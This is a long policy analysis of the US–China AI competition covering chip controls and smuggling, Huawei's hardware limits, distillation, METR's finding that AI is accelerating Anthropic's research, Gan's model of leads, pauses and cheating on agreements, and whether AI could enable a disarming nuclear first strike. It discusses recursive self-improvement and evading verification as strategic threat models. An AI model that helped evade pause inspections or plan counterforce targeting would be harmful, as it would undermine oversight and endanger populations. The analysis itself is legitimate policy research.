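Customs records track where chips are but not who uses them, so chips that a Chinese company rents in Malaysia don't count toward China's share. Smuggling also makes the records less reliable. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch's median estimate is that, by the end of 2025, smugglers had brought chips into China with the combined computing power of 660,000 Nvidia H100s, a leading chip of 2022. That would be about a third of the country's compute, but the figure could be anywhere from 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents.

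ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* compares two independent estimates of China's AI computing capacity. One researcher added up shipments, smuggling, domestic production and rented capacity, and got 2.7 million H100-equivalents. A colleague estimated that Chinese companies' AI work needs about 558,000 and assumed that only 20 percent of the country's chips are busy at any moment, which implies a total of 2.8 million. The close match depends on that 20 percent assumption. The colleague thought the share could be as low as 10 percent or as high as 30, which would put the total between 1.9 and 5.6 million.

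These uncertainties are too small to reverse the comparison. Epoch AI expects Nvidia alone to ship 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026, about eight times ChinaTalk's estimate of the total Chinese companies could use.

National totals of compute would matter less if China pooled its chips in a single project. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* observes that the compute in a single project matters most, and that America's is split among several companies. It puts OpenAI's share of the world's advanced compute at only 5 to 10 percent, and DeepSeek's at barely 1 percent. A Chinese project with all of the country's compute could therefore have rivalled one of the big American companies. Beijing has not pooled the country's chips, and to do so it would have to take them away from everyone else who uses them. China's data centres are also small by American standards. Epoch estimates that Huawei's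 data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7 percent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

### Controls on chips, tools and rented capacity

American controls limited the performance of chips that could be sold to China, so Nvidia designed weaker ones for that market. In 2025 Chinese regulators banned purchases of two of them, the H20 and the RTX Pro 6000D, ostensibly to promote domestic chips, according to the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank. That December, Trump approved sales to China of the H200, a much better chip. IFP (2026) estimated that the new rule could permit exports of up to a million chips, with about four times the total computing power of the chips China could manufacture that year.

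By May 2026 the Commerce Department had licensed 879,868 Nvidia and AMD chips for export to China, out of more than 3.4 million requested, according to congressional data in a Russian news report, *США разрешили отправить в Китай почти 900 тысяч ИИ-ускорителей Nvidia и AMD* (2026). None had shipped by 11 May, and Nvidia has since stopped sending H200s to China. SAN's *The US is winning the AI race* reports that Beijing had not approved the purchases, because officials were still debating whether to favour domestic production.

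Beijing seems willing to accept less compute now so that Chinese chipmakers have customers. Nvidia's shipments to China fell 44 percent to 678,000 chips in the first half of 2026, according to figures from the research firm IDC in *Доля Nvidia на китайском рынке ИИ-ускорителей рухнула до 34%* (2026). Huawei shipped 572,000. It is hard to say how much of China's shortage American policy has caused, because Chinese companies might have bought many more Nvidia chips if their own government had let them.

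Controls on chipmaking tools do more lasting damage. They keep the most advanced lithography machines from SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer. SMIC can make finer circuits with older machines by printing each layer in several passes, but this is slower, costs more and ruins more chips. For a time Chinese companies avoided the problem by having chips made abroad. According to IFP, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC helped produce over three million advanced dies (the pieces of silicon that do the calculating) for them, sometimes in breach of American rules.

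Chinese companies also got round the controls by renting chips. In October 2023 the United States banned exports of advanced chips to third countries if they were "for an entity" with headquarters in China. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains that the rule did not expressly mention renting, and data centres serving Chinese customers then opened in Southeast Asia. According to ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, by November 2026 rented chips made up about a fifth of China's compute and a third of the compute Chinese companies could use to train frontier models. The second share is higher because rented chips sit in larger clusters.

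In mid-November, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) introduced a rule to restrict renting. BIS (2026) said the rule was meant to stop companies from getting round existing restrictions through data centres in third countries. Under the rule, a supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to any foreign data centre that gives Chinese-owned companies access to more than about 760 H100s' worth of computing power. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) adds that chips already installed abroad can fall under the rule if the data centre starts renting them to such companies. Exporters also need licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, and chip manufacturers face stricter checks on who their customers are.

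ChinaTalk modelled how much the rule would slow China down. In its model, by the end of 2028, Chinese companies reach a given level of frontier compute a little over a month later for every 10 percentage points of rented compute that the rule stops. A six-month delay would therefore require the rule to stop about half of the renting.

That is uncertain. The rule exempts chips used only for commercial recommendation systems, and ByteDance, which owns TikTok, is probably the biggest customer in Johor, the Malaysian state with most of the rented capacity. Chinese companies can apparently still rent inside the United States, though ChinaTalk expects officials to close that gap. They can also go through intermediaries. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) identifies a legal weakness. The bureau used to advise that selling computing capacity as a service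 was outside the export rules, and it had backed a bill in Congress to give it the power to regulate such sales.

### When Chinese chips could compete

Huawei is China's leading designer of AI chips. Epoch expects it to make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, against Nvidia's 5.9 million. Its best chip, the Ascend 950, does about half as much arithmetic per second as Nvidia's H100 and roughly a seventh as much as Nvidia's current B300. Adjusted for quality, Huawei's output comes to less than 4 percent of Nvidia's.

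Even this depends on parts that Huawei may not be able to replace. Only about 240,000 of the 1.5 million chips use Chinese-made HBM. Another 750,000 use slower memory, and most of the rest rely on foreign HBM that Chinese firms stockpiled before the United States restricted it in December 2024. Epoch expects that stockpile to run out this year. If Huawei had only Chinese HBM, its output could stay around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028.

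Epoch breaks that gap down into how much usable HBM each company has and how much computing power it gets from each gigabyte. Multiplying the two gives the company's total computing power.

| Nvidia's advantage over Huawei, with only Chinese HBM | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Usable HBM | 73 times | 11 times |
| Computing power per gigabyte | 2.7 times | 9 times |
| Total computing power | About 200 times | About 100 times |

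China's memory makers are catching up quickly, but Nvidia's better chips offset much of the gain. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of high-bandwidth memory in 2028, its output would be about 11 percent of Nvidia's. On very optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory, Huawei's output in 2030 would reach 12 to 18 percent of Nvidia's output in 2028.

The comparison leaves out Huawei's Chinese competitors and Google, which designs its own AI chips, so it is not quite a comparison between countries.

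Huawei compares better with Nvidia on memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip can move data to and from memory. If Huawei's newest chip costs $20,000 and Nvidia's B300 costs $40,000, as Epoch assumes, Nvidia offers 3.4 times as much arithmetic per dollar but about the same bandwidth per dollar. Bandwidth often limits how fast a model can generate text, so Huawei is closer to competing for running models than for training them. Huawei also plans to connect up to 8,192 chips in one system to make up for the weakness of each chip, but that requires very good software, which it lacks. When DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips, Huawei sent engineers to help, but DeepSeek still had to go back to Nvidia chips.

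Forecasts of when China will overcome its disadvantage in AI chips differ by many years. *Escape Velocity*, by the technology consultancy Futurum, expects Chinese AI processors to stop depending on foreign technology in 2027 or 2028. It stresses that Huawei's quarterly revenue from AI processors grew nearly fourteenfold between late 2023 and late 2025. Epoch expects Huawei's chips to remain three to four years behind until at least 2030, and Wang expects China to need a decade or more. McGuire also argues in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that Huawei cannot catch Nvidia.

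Epoch's forecast is the most convincing because it tracks memory supply and circuit density. Revenue mostly shows that Chinese companies are buying chips, and many of them have little choice. But Epoch's forecast is less convincing after 2030. By then China may have its own advanced lithography machines, and Huawei plans to start stacking layers of circuits, which would let it fit more computing power into a chip without finer printing. Nvidia expects to be stacking them two years before Huawei.

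### When electricity becomes the limit

China leads in electricity by a wider ratio than the United States leads in chips. Wang writes that China has added nearly 2,000 gigawatts of generating capacity since 2020, against roughly 200 in the United States. For 2025 alone, SAN gives 540 gigawatts against 54. These numbers exaggerate the difference because much of China's new capacity is wind and solar, which usually produce well below their maximum, but the difference is still very large.

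But extra electricity helps only a country that has chips to run, as Qian argued. Colossus used 300 megawatts for its 200,000 chips, or 1.5 kilowatts each. At that rate, all the chips Huawei makes in 2026 would need 2.25 gigawatts, less than half a percent of the capacity China added in 2025. If all of Nvidia's chips stayed in the United States, they would need about 9 gigawatts, a sixth of what the country added. Newer chips draw more than 1.5 kilowatts each, but China would have plenty of power to spare even if Huawei's chips needed several times as much.

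The United States might not hold its advantage in chips, because it could run short of electricity to power them. The power needs of leading AI supercomputers doubled every year from 2019 to 2025. If the power needed to run the chips Nvidia makes each year also doubled annually, it would rise from 9 gigawatts in 2026 to 72 in 2029, more than all the generating capacity the United States added in 2025. Homes, factories and electric cars need new capacity too. Some companies would run short much sooner, because a data centre needs power in a particular place and the local grid may take years to connect it.

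Electricity becomes the limit when a company has more chips than it can power. That could slow the United States before 2030 without helping China much, since China would still be short of chips. For electricity to put China ahead, the American shortage would have to last until China could make or buy many more chips. China could then use its cheap power to run more chips despite their inefficiency. But American companies would have several years to build their own power stations or put data centres abroad.

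### How much capability compute buys

American models are only about half a year ahead of Chinese ones, even though the United States has seven times as much compute. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) reports an IFP analysis that helps to explain why. American developers had about 16 times as much compute for training, which would imply a lead of 13 months, but Chinese companies closed roughly half of that gap through distillation.

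A sixteenfold American advantage is four doublings, so each doubling corresponds to about three and a quarter months. The table applies the same rate to other ratios, on the assumption that distillation always recovers half.

| American advantage in training compute | Lead without distillation | Lead with distillation |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 3 months | 2 months |
| 7 times | 9 months | 5 months |
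| 16 times | 13 months | 6.5 months |
| 100 times | 22 months | 11 months |

The real relationship is surely less regular, but the table shows why a growing advantage in chips might be hard to notice in the models. Doubling the advantage would add less than two months to the lead, which is within the error of most measurements. The table also suggests that preventing distillation would lengthen the lead as much as making the compute advantage 16 times larger.

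Efficiency gains let developers reach the same performance with less compute, which makes it harder to judge whether an advantage in chips can be held. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023), Pilz, Heim and Brown argue that these gains have two effects. The access effect is that more developers can reach a given level of performance. The performance effect is that each developer gets better performance from the compute it already has.

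If a leader has 100 units of compute and a follower has 10, a new method that makes training ten times as efficient lets the follower match the leader's old model, which required 100 units. But the leader can use the same method to build a model that would have required 1,000, so it stays ahead by the same ratio. This favours the leader if what matters is having the best model, but the follower if some fixed level of ability is enough, for example to find weaknesses in an old computer system.

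The argument assumes that both sides get the new method. Leaders can keep methods secret, though often not for long. Epoch AI cites a small academic team that came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release. Followers also develop their own methods. After the 2022 controls, Chinese researchers shifted towards techniques that use less compute, according to *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*.

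Developers need compute to find new methods as well as to use them, because they test ideas by running experiments. This is why Anthropic expects an advantage in compute to compound, though it is not a neutral source, since it wants tighter chip controls. Companies also need chips to serve their customers.

Chinese developers' behaviour also suggests that they need better chips. ChinaTalk cites an analysis by Will DePue, formerly of OpenAI, which found signs that four Chinese companies had trained six leading models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Chinese companies can get these chips only by renting or smuggling them. Understanding AI's *A big lesson of my China visit* concludes that compute shortages are holding back Chinese AI, and cites an estimate that OpenAI has about as much compute as the whole Chinese industry.

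A chip lead therefore appears durable until at least about 2030, but so far it has produced only a modest lead in models. Whether AI-accelerated research will make the same chips more useful is a separate question.

### What would show that the advantage is lasting

The next two years should provide a good test, because Huawei's supply of foreign memory chips is running out and the rental rule threatens the clusters that Chinese companies use for frontier training. If the Commerce Department enforces the rule and Chinese models fall further behind by 2028, the controls will have turned an advantage in chips into a longer lead in capability. But if American companies have also become better at preventing distillation, it will be unclear how much of the longer lag is due to the controls. If the lag stays at six or seven months even though Chinese companies have lost much of their rented compute,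 chips matter less than supporters of the controls believe.

A surge in Chinese memory production would be an early sign that the advantage is temporary. Epoch's forecast relies on an estimate that CXMT, China's largest memory maker, will raise its HBM production from 30,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026 to 100,000 at the end of 2028. Much faster growth would undermine the forecast, especially if the chips using the memory also improved. A Chinese lithography machine that could print the finest circuits in large volumes would matter even more, because it would remove the limit on SMIC that Epoch expects to last until after 2030.

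Another sign would be a frontier model trained entirely on Chinese chips. Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, claims to have trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic processors, one of several claims Cunningham examines in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*. A model that large is not necessarily at the frontier. Stronger evidence would be Chinese developers continuing to choose domestic chips for their best models when they were free to buy Nvidia's.

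## Whether a lead grows or shrinks as AI speeds up AI research

If AI does more of the research, a six-month lead will contain more progress than it does now, and the same chips may produce a larger gap in ability. But a follower also gets methods and abilities from the leader, a process known as knowledge spillover. The lead grows only if research speeds up more than spillover does.

### How a follower learns from a leader

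The easiest way to learn from a rival is to read what it publishes, because a description of a working method saves months of failed experiments. Anthropic has become careful about what it reveals. In 2026 it let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, study how much AI was speeding up its research. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), the company then removed from the published report most of the evidence METR had found most useful. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, admitted that this made METR's work harder to check, but said that explaining the speed-up risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster".

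Open-weight models let rivals examine a finished model and train it further. This currently helps American companies at least as much as Chinese ones, since the best open-weight models are Chinese. American companies disagree about whether to release more of their own. In July 2026 Google, Microsoft, Meta, Nvidia and others signed a letter supporting open-weight models. OpenAI signed later, but Anthropic did not. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic, Nvidia and Big AI* quotes Amodei as saying that Anthropic had never advocated a ban, and that open models without dangerous abilities were a public good.

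Researchers who change jobs take unpublished knowledge with them. Some heads of AI research at Chinese companies, including Yang Zhilin of Moonshot AI and Yao Shunyu of Tencent, used to work or study in the United States. But Qian cites a study of 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, which found that 87 were still at American institutions in 2025. Chinese companies also pay roughly an eighth as much as American ones. Hiring therefore probably moves less knowledge to China than these examples suggest, although a single well-placed researcher could bring a valuable method.

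Distillation requires only access to the stronger model. A developer sends it many questions, saves the answers and trains a weaker model to produce similar ones. Companies legitimately do this with their own models to make smaller versions that cost less to run. Anthropic and the Trump administration accuse Chinese companies of doing it to American models without permission and on an industrial scale. *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026) reports that Anthropic blamed the practice in July 2026 for a rapidly closing gap.

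The same month, Amodei said that distillation partly makes up for a shortage of chips because it uses much less compute than training a model from scratch. He thought it could bring Chinese models to within a few months of the American frontier, but not level with it or past it. That is plausible, since a model that learns only from another model's answers has less and less to learn as it catches up. Amodei has a commercial interest in stopping distillation, but the IFP estimate that it closes about half of the gap is consistent with his view.

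Companies can block suspicious accounts, but they have to sell access to their models, and a distiller can pose as an ordinary customer. They get little help from Washington. NDTV reports that by September 2026 the Trump administration had held off on sanctioning Chinese companies found to have systematically distilled American models. Officials had to consider China's ability to cut off rare earths, which American weapons manufacturers need.

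A company can prevent distillation altogether by keeping a model to itself. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, between July and October 2026 Anthropic finished training three models that it had not released by early November. Nobody outside the company could query them. A company that withholds a model gives up the money it would have earned from customers, and the protection ends when the model goes on sale.

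Theft could help a rival catch up. Stolen training methods can be reused, whereas stolen parameters provide only one finished model. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei has called for stronger protection against model theft. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) listed protecting parameters and training secrets among the problems that researchers had yet to solve. Successful thefts may go unnoticed, so this route to catching up is the hardest to measure.

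### Gan's model of catching up

The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, combines all these channels in one number. The model has a leader and a follower, and the follower progresses in two ways:

follower's progress per month = its own research + δ × (leader's capability − follower's capability)

Spillover closes a fraction δ of the gap each month, and Gan's main estimate of δ is 0.106. The follower has more to copy when the gap is wide, so spillover shrinks as the gap narrows.

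Gan measures capability on a scale from 0, where AI can automate machine-learning engineering, to 1, where it surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed, the leader takes 18 months to get from 0 to 1. The follower's research speeds up along the way because its compute doubles every six months and better models make the research more productive. But four times the compute only doubles the speed of research, so growth in compute alone doubles that speed once a year.

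Suppose the leader reaches 0 on this scale and stops, with the follower six months behind. If the follower did no research of its own, spillover would halve the gap about every 6.5 months (ln 2 ÷ 0.106) but never close it, so the follower needs its own research to catch up fully. The table sets the starting gap at 100 and follows Gan's equation from there.

| Months after the leader stops | Gap with spillover alone | Gap with spillover and own research | Monthly gain from spillover | Monthly gain from own research |
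|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 10.6 | 2.4 |
| 3 | 73 | 66 | 7.0 | 3.0 |
| 6 | 53 | 39 | 4.2 | 3.7 |
| 9 | 38 | 18 | 1.9 | 4.5 |
| 12 | 28 | 0 | 0 | 5.5 |

At first, 81 percent of the follower's progress comes from spillover. By month 9, most of it comes from the follower's own research, which is slow. The follower therefore needs 12 months to catch up, although it started only six months behind.

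If the leader stopped, a follower that had kept pace entirely through its own research, with no spillover, would catch up in six months. If it also had as much compute as the leader, it would need only 4.4 months, because it would have more compute than the leader had when it covered the same ground. The length of a lag is therefore a poor guide to how long a leader could stop before losing its lead. That also depends on how the follower has kept pace.

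### How far to trust the numbers

The six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time are assumptions Gan took from a scenario by the AI Futures Project. Gan then chose the fraction of 0.106 and the speed of the follower's own research to fit those two numbers. Nobody has measured the 81 percent, which follows from these choices and is very sensitive to them. In a simpler version of the model, where research speeds stay constant, a 12-month catch-up time implies that 94 percent of progress comes from spillover if the lag is four months, and 58 percent if it is eight.

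The follower in the main case is also weaker than China. Gan calculates that the follower's own research is equal to what 1.7 percent of the leader's compute would produce. In the IFP analysis, American developers had about 16 times as much training compute as Chinese ones, which would put China at about 6 percent. Research speed grows with the square root of compute in this model, so China would do research about a quarter as fast as the United States. That is close to one of Gan's other cases, in which the follower does research 27 percent as fast as the leader, gets 61 percent of its initial progress from spillover, and catches up in 9.1 months. If the rest of the model is right, nine months is a better estimate for China than 12.

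### When both sides speed up

A leader that keeps going can keep its lead indefinitely. In the constant-speed version of the model, the gap settles at the size where spillover makes up the difference between the two countries' research speeds:

lasting gap = (leader's speed − follower's own research speed) ÷ δ

For example, suppose the leader gains 10 points a month and the follower gains 1.3 from its own research, roughly the ratio in Gan's main case. The gap holds steady when spillover gives the follower the other 8.7 points a month. This happens at a gap of 8.7 ÷ 0.106, or 82 points, which is 8.2 months of the leader's progress. The table shows how the result changes if AI speeds up research, spillover or both.

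| Change | Lasting gap in points | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82 | 8.2 |
| Both countries' research doubles in speed | 164 | 8.2 |
| Only the leader's research doubles in speed | 176 | 8.8 |
| Research in both countries and spillover all double in speed | 82 | 4.1 |
| Research in both countries doubles in speed and spillover halves | 328 | 16.4 |

If AI speeds up research but not copying, the gap in ability doubles while the lag in months stays the same. The gap does not grow if AI speeds up both equally.

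In Gan's model, the lag barely increases even when only the leader speeds up, because a larger gap gives the follower more to copy. The model assumes that the follower absorbs the same fraction of any gap each month (δ = 0.106), so the lag could never settle above 1 ÷ 0.106, or 9.4 months, however fast the leader went. That is a strong assumption, because the gap includes methods that the follower lacks the chips to use. A lead could keep lengthening only if spillover weakened, and the model cannot show whether it will.

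Spillover might weaken if companies keep more models and methods secret and fewer people take part in the research. It might also strengthen, because a follower could use capable AI to read every published paper, reproduce the promising methods and work out how a rival's product behaves, much faster than its staff could. American and Chinese developers have both used AI in their work while the lag has stayed around six or seven months, which is what a steady δ would produce. But for most of that time, AI did much less of the research than it does now.

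### How much AI has speeded up research

The best evidence that research is accelerating comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published in November 2026. METR spent 11 weeks examining the company's data on training, computing and unreleased models, and interviewed its staff. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it thought the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times.

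The estimate rests mainly on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The Indian Express reported that the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to AI but stressed that this figure was very uncertain. If AI accounts for 80 percent of a rise from 1 to 1.9, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7. The staff mostly used AI as an assistant and kept control of the research, though METR saw signs that AI would soon contribute more on its own.

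In informal polls, Anthropic's employees gave much higher estimates, saying the newest internal model made them up to 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence, partly because people answered with little thought. Even if the estimates were accurate, the whole company would not necessarily be moving 12 times as fast. Readers discussing a post by METR's Thomas Kwa point out that faster coding helps only until the rest of the work becomes the bottleneck. If AI made half of a project go 12 times as fast and didn't speed up the other half, the whole project would go only about 1.8 times as fast.

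METR also listed reasons its estimate might be wrong. Its index covers tasks that are easy to check, and AI may have improved more on these than on others. Progress may also have been unusually slow in the earlier period, which would make the recent pace look faster. On the other hand, further automation could speed up progress again. METR saw no sign of a major obstacle in the next 12 months, but it had little confidence in this conclusion, and its view of possible obstacles changed several times during the study.

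Much of the acceleration is hard to see from outside. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could argue that the rate of progress had not changed, apart from a jump at Mythos. That argument is much harder to make when the unreleased models are included. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR compared Anthropic's public risk report from August with a private version and found that the public one understated the acceleration. Some experts had expected much less acceleration, including the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who Mowshowitz reports had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

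OpenAI says it is "making strong progress" toward building an AI researcher that could advance deep learning by March 2028, according to The Indian Express. This is a goal, and it doesn't show how much research OpenAI's models can do today.

METR concluded that AI at Anthropic could not yet make the most important contributions to training a model on its own, according to McCandlish's statement in ETV Bharat. The pace of research could still have doubled, because AI can speed it up a good deal by writing code and running experiments while people supply most of the important ideas. The effect on the lead is mixed. Faster experiments favour the company with the most chips, which is currently an American one. But people can still take their ideas with them when they leave, so the old spillover channels remain open for now.

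METR's study covers only Anthropic, so it is not evidence that the United States is accelerating more than China. Amodei writes that AI is starting to improve AI across the industry. A Chinese company with models six months behind has AI assistants about as good as Anthropic's were six months earlier. If it has enough compute to use them, it should get a similar boost about six months after Anthropic. In that case the lag in months would stay the same while the gap in ability grew.

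### Slowing down without losing the lead

Faster progress also makes it more urgent to decide how much a leader can slow down without falling behind. Amodei argues that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead. He expressed a similar view in an earlier ChinaTalk interview, where he called the argument that China would jump ahead if America slowed itself down "absolutely correct".

Under Amodei's rule, a lead of six or seven months leaves less than a year for safety work. He hopes that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of ability would greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. This helps explain why he wants to widen the lead first. The lead of 12 to 24 months that Anthropic thinks possible by 2028 would match the time he wants.

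Gan's model suggests that the rule is too strict. A leader six months ahead could stop for 12 months in the main case, or about nine against a follower more like China. It could slow down for much longer. Once the two countries are level, the follower has nothing left to copy, and whichever uses more compute for research moves ahead. The leader would therefore only have to keep using at least as much compute for research as the follower to avoid being overtaken. In the main case, this is less than 1 percent of the leader's total compute, compared with 50 percent at full speed.

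A leader that slowed that much would still be ahead, but it would have almost no time to respond if the follower surprised it. Gan also tested rules under which the leader slows down mainly near the end, when its models are most dangerous. One rule makes researchers use AI that is some months old, which is one way to impose the kind of speed limit on self-improvement that Amodei proposed in November. When the follower kept racing, this rule raised the chance of a catastrophe from 80 to 87 percent, because the follower's own dangerous models had time to catch up. The 80 percent comes largely from the scenario Gan borrowed, so the direction of the change is more informative than its size.

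Gan therefore favours an agreement under which both countries stop. The problem is that either could cheat. During a pause, the gap between their models stays the same but their compute keeps growing, so the longer the pause lasts, the less time inspectors would have to catch a secret programme before it overtook the leader. Such a programme would need 12 months if it began on the first day, 8.6 months if it began a year later and 5.7 months if it began after two years.

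To see when an agreement would break down, Gan assigns values to the outcomes. Each country gets 2.5 if both pause, 1.0 if both race and 3.2 if it cheats without being caught in time. If it is caught in time, both countries race and it gets 1.0. If the chance of being caught in time is p, the expected value of cheating is 3.2 × (1 − p) + 1.0 × p, which falls to 2.5 when p is about 32 percent. For the agreement to hold, inspections must have at least that chance of catching a cheater in time, and the burden of achieving this grows as the time available shrinks. Neither country will accept a burden greater than 1.5, the difference in value between pausing and racing.

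In Gan's example, inspections become too expensive after about 19 months. If they cost half as much, they remain worthwhile for almost 32 months, and if they cost twice as much, the agreement never starts. Gan says some of the values have no evidence behind them, so these figures mean little as forecasts. The useful finding is that a pause gets harder to police even if neither side's models improve.

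Getting China to agree may be harder still. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* objects that Amodei asks the United States to slow down and widen its lead at the same time. It also doubts that anyone could check a limit on self-improvement, because a data centre training its successor looks much like one answering customers' questions. Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the Chinese state newspaper Global Times interpreted the proposal as an attempt to hold China back. Bauschard adds that an overwhelming American lead might give Beijing a reason to act while it believed it still could.

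In December 2026 Qian raised a different objection, that Americans may never consider any lead large enough to slow down. The policies meant to make pacing possible include advancing American AI through recursive self-improvement, which pacing is supposed to restrain. Better test results wouldn't reassure people who suspect that China has some advantage the tests miss. Qian thinks the problem is more psychological than technical, and warns that "get ahead first" could become a "permanent cudgel" against any attempt to regulate the speed of AI.

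Qian's evidence comes partly from conversations on one trip to Washington, and "never" is hard to prove. But the objection exposes a gap in Amodei's position, because he says how much a given lead would allow but not how large it must be before slowing down should begin. Gan's model shows that such a threshold could be specified. If the follower gets nothing from spillover, an agreement can start when the follower is 4.9 months behind with a quarter of the leader's compute, 7.3 months behind with half, or 11.6 months behind with equal compute. China has less than a quarter of America's compute and is six or seven months behind, so on the model's admittedly invented payoffs, the American lead is already large enough for an agreement to start.

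## Whether an AI lead could overcome a nuclear-armed rival

A country that widened its lead in AI would still face a nuclear-armed rival. The United States and China can each expect to retaliate after a nuclear attack, an ability strategists call second-strike capability. Sam Winter-Levy, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, argued in Foreign Affairs in 2025 that this limits the value of any AI lead. They explained the argument at length to 80,000 Hours.

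Some argue that nuclear weapons make a dispute depend less on who is stronger and more on who will run the greater risk. The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, yet Washington has little leverage over matters that Moscow cares about enough to risk escalation. Nuclear weapons would protect the United States in the same way if China pulled ahead in AI. CSIS's *AI and Grand Strategy* argues that a Chinese lead matters only if it grows large enough to threaten the American homeland, whereas Bessent's view is that nothing else would matter if China led.

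Anyone who thinks, as Aschenbrenner does, that superintelligence would overcome a nuclear deterrent has to explain how the leading country would escape retaliation. It could destroy its rival's weapons before launch, stop the launch order from reaching them, or shoot down the missiles in flight.

### How reliable a first strike would have to be

Suppose a country has 100 launchers with one warhead each, and each launcher has the same chance of surviving a surprise attack, independent of the others. The table shows what would happen to the attacker.

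| Chance of destroying each launcher | Chance of intercepting each surviving missile | Average hits on the attacker | Chance of no hits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | None | 5 | 0.6% |
| 95% | 80% | 1 | 37% |
| 99% | 80% | 0.2 | 82% |
| 99.9% | 80% | 0.02 | 98% |

Even in the third row, the attacker faces an almost one in five risk of a nuclear explosion at home. Real failures would also tend to happen together, because one wrong assumption about decoys could spare dozens of launchers. A single submarine can carry up to 200 warheads.

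The attacker would have to know these percentages in advance, but it cannot rehearse an attack on another country's whole arsenal. Lalwani asks whether a president would trust an AI system's report of the location of every Chinese weapon. A president who acted on that report would be risking American cities on an untried system.

Some strategists think an attack can be worthwhile even if some of the enemy's nuclear weapons survive. American policy has long aimed at "damage limitation", on the view that losing two cities is very different from losing 20. If China believed that AI had given the United States the ability to limit damage in this way, American threats might become more credible without either side firing a weapon. AI could therefore shift the bargaining well before it made a disarming strike possible. How far it did so would depend on leaders' nerve rather than on the quality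 of sensors.

### Finding submarines and mobile launchers

Submarines are the hardest weapons to find. They hide in tens of millions of square miles of ocean, seawater blocks radar, and modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with each other. AI could combine faint signals from sonar, magnetic sensors that detect steel hulls, and satellite radar that picks up wakes on the surface.

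*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) makes the strongest case that such a search could succeed. A country with a large AI lead would build a dense constellation of radar satellites, and satellites whose laser pulses can detect submarines down to 200 metres in clear weather. The satellites would detect each submarine only occasionally, so underwater drones would have to follow it.

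The defender can jam the sensors used to track its submarines, play recordings of submarines through underwater loudspeakers, or keep its real ones close to home, where its own ships and sensors protect them. Today's underwater drones also have little endurance. Winter-Levy cites work by Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain a reliable second-strike force for at least 20 years.

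That forecast might not hold if science sped up greatly. In *AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) imagine that by 2030 AI makes undersea sensing advance ten times as fast. A decade would then bring a century's worth of progress, before the last of the US Navy's planned Columbia-class submarines had gone on its first patrol. The example is only an illustration, and it leaves out how the same acceleration would help efforts to make submarines quieter.

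Submarines have been vulnerable before. From the 1960s to the 1980s the US Navy was good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. But it never came close to being able to destroy them all at once, and the Soviet navy eventually adapted.

Mobile launchers, the missile-carrying trucks that China and Russia use, look like an easier problem for AI. American agencies probably already collect more satellite images and intercepted signals than their analysts can read. AI could use these to narrow the area where a launcher might be, and the attacker could then bombard that whole area with nuclear warheads. But the counter-measures are cheap. The defender can hang netting over roads, build decoys, drive faster or, in a crisis, shoot down satellites.

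*How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette et al., 2026), a RAND study, gives a more general reason to expect that hiding will remain possible. The study considers hiding against finding, quantity against quality, centralised against decentralised command, and cyber attack against cyber defence. According to ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots*, it describes "fog of war machines", AI systems that coordinate decoys, fake radio traffic and troop movements to confuse an enemy's sensors. It adds that combining data from many sensors is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every case quickly.

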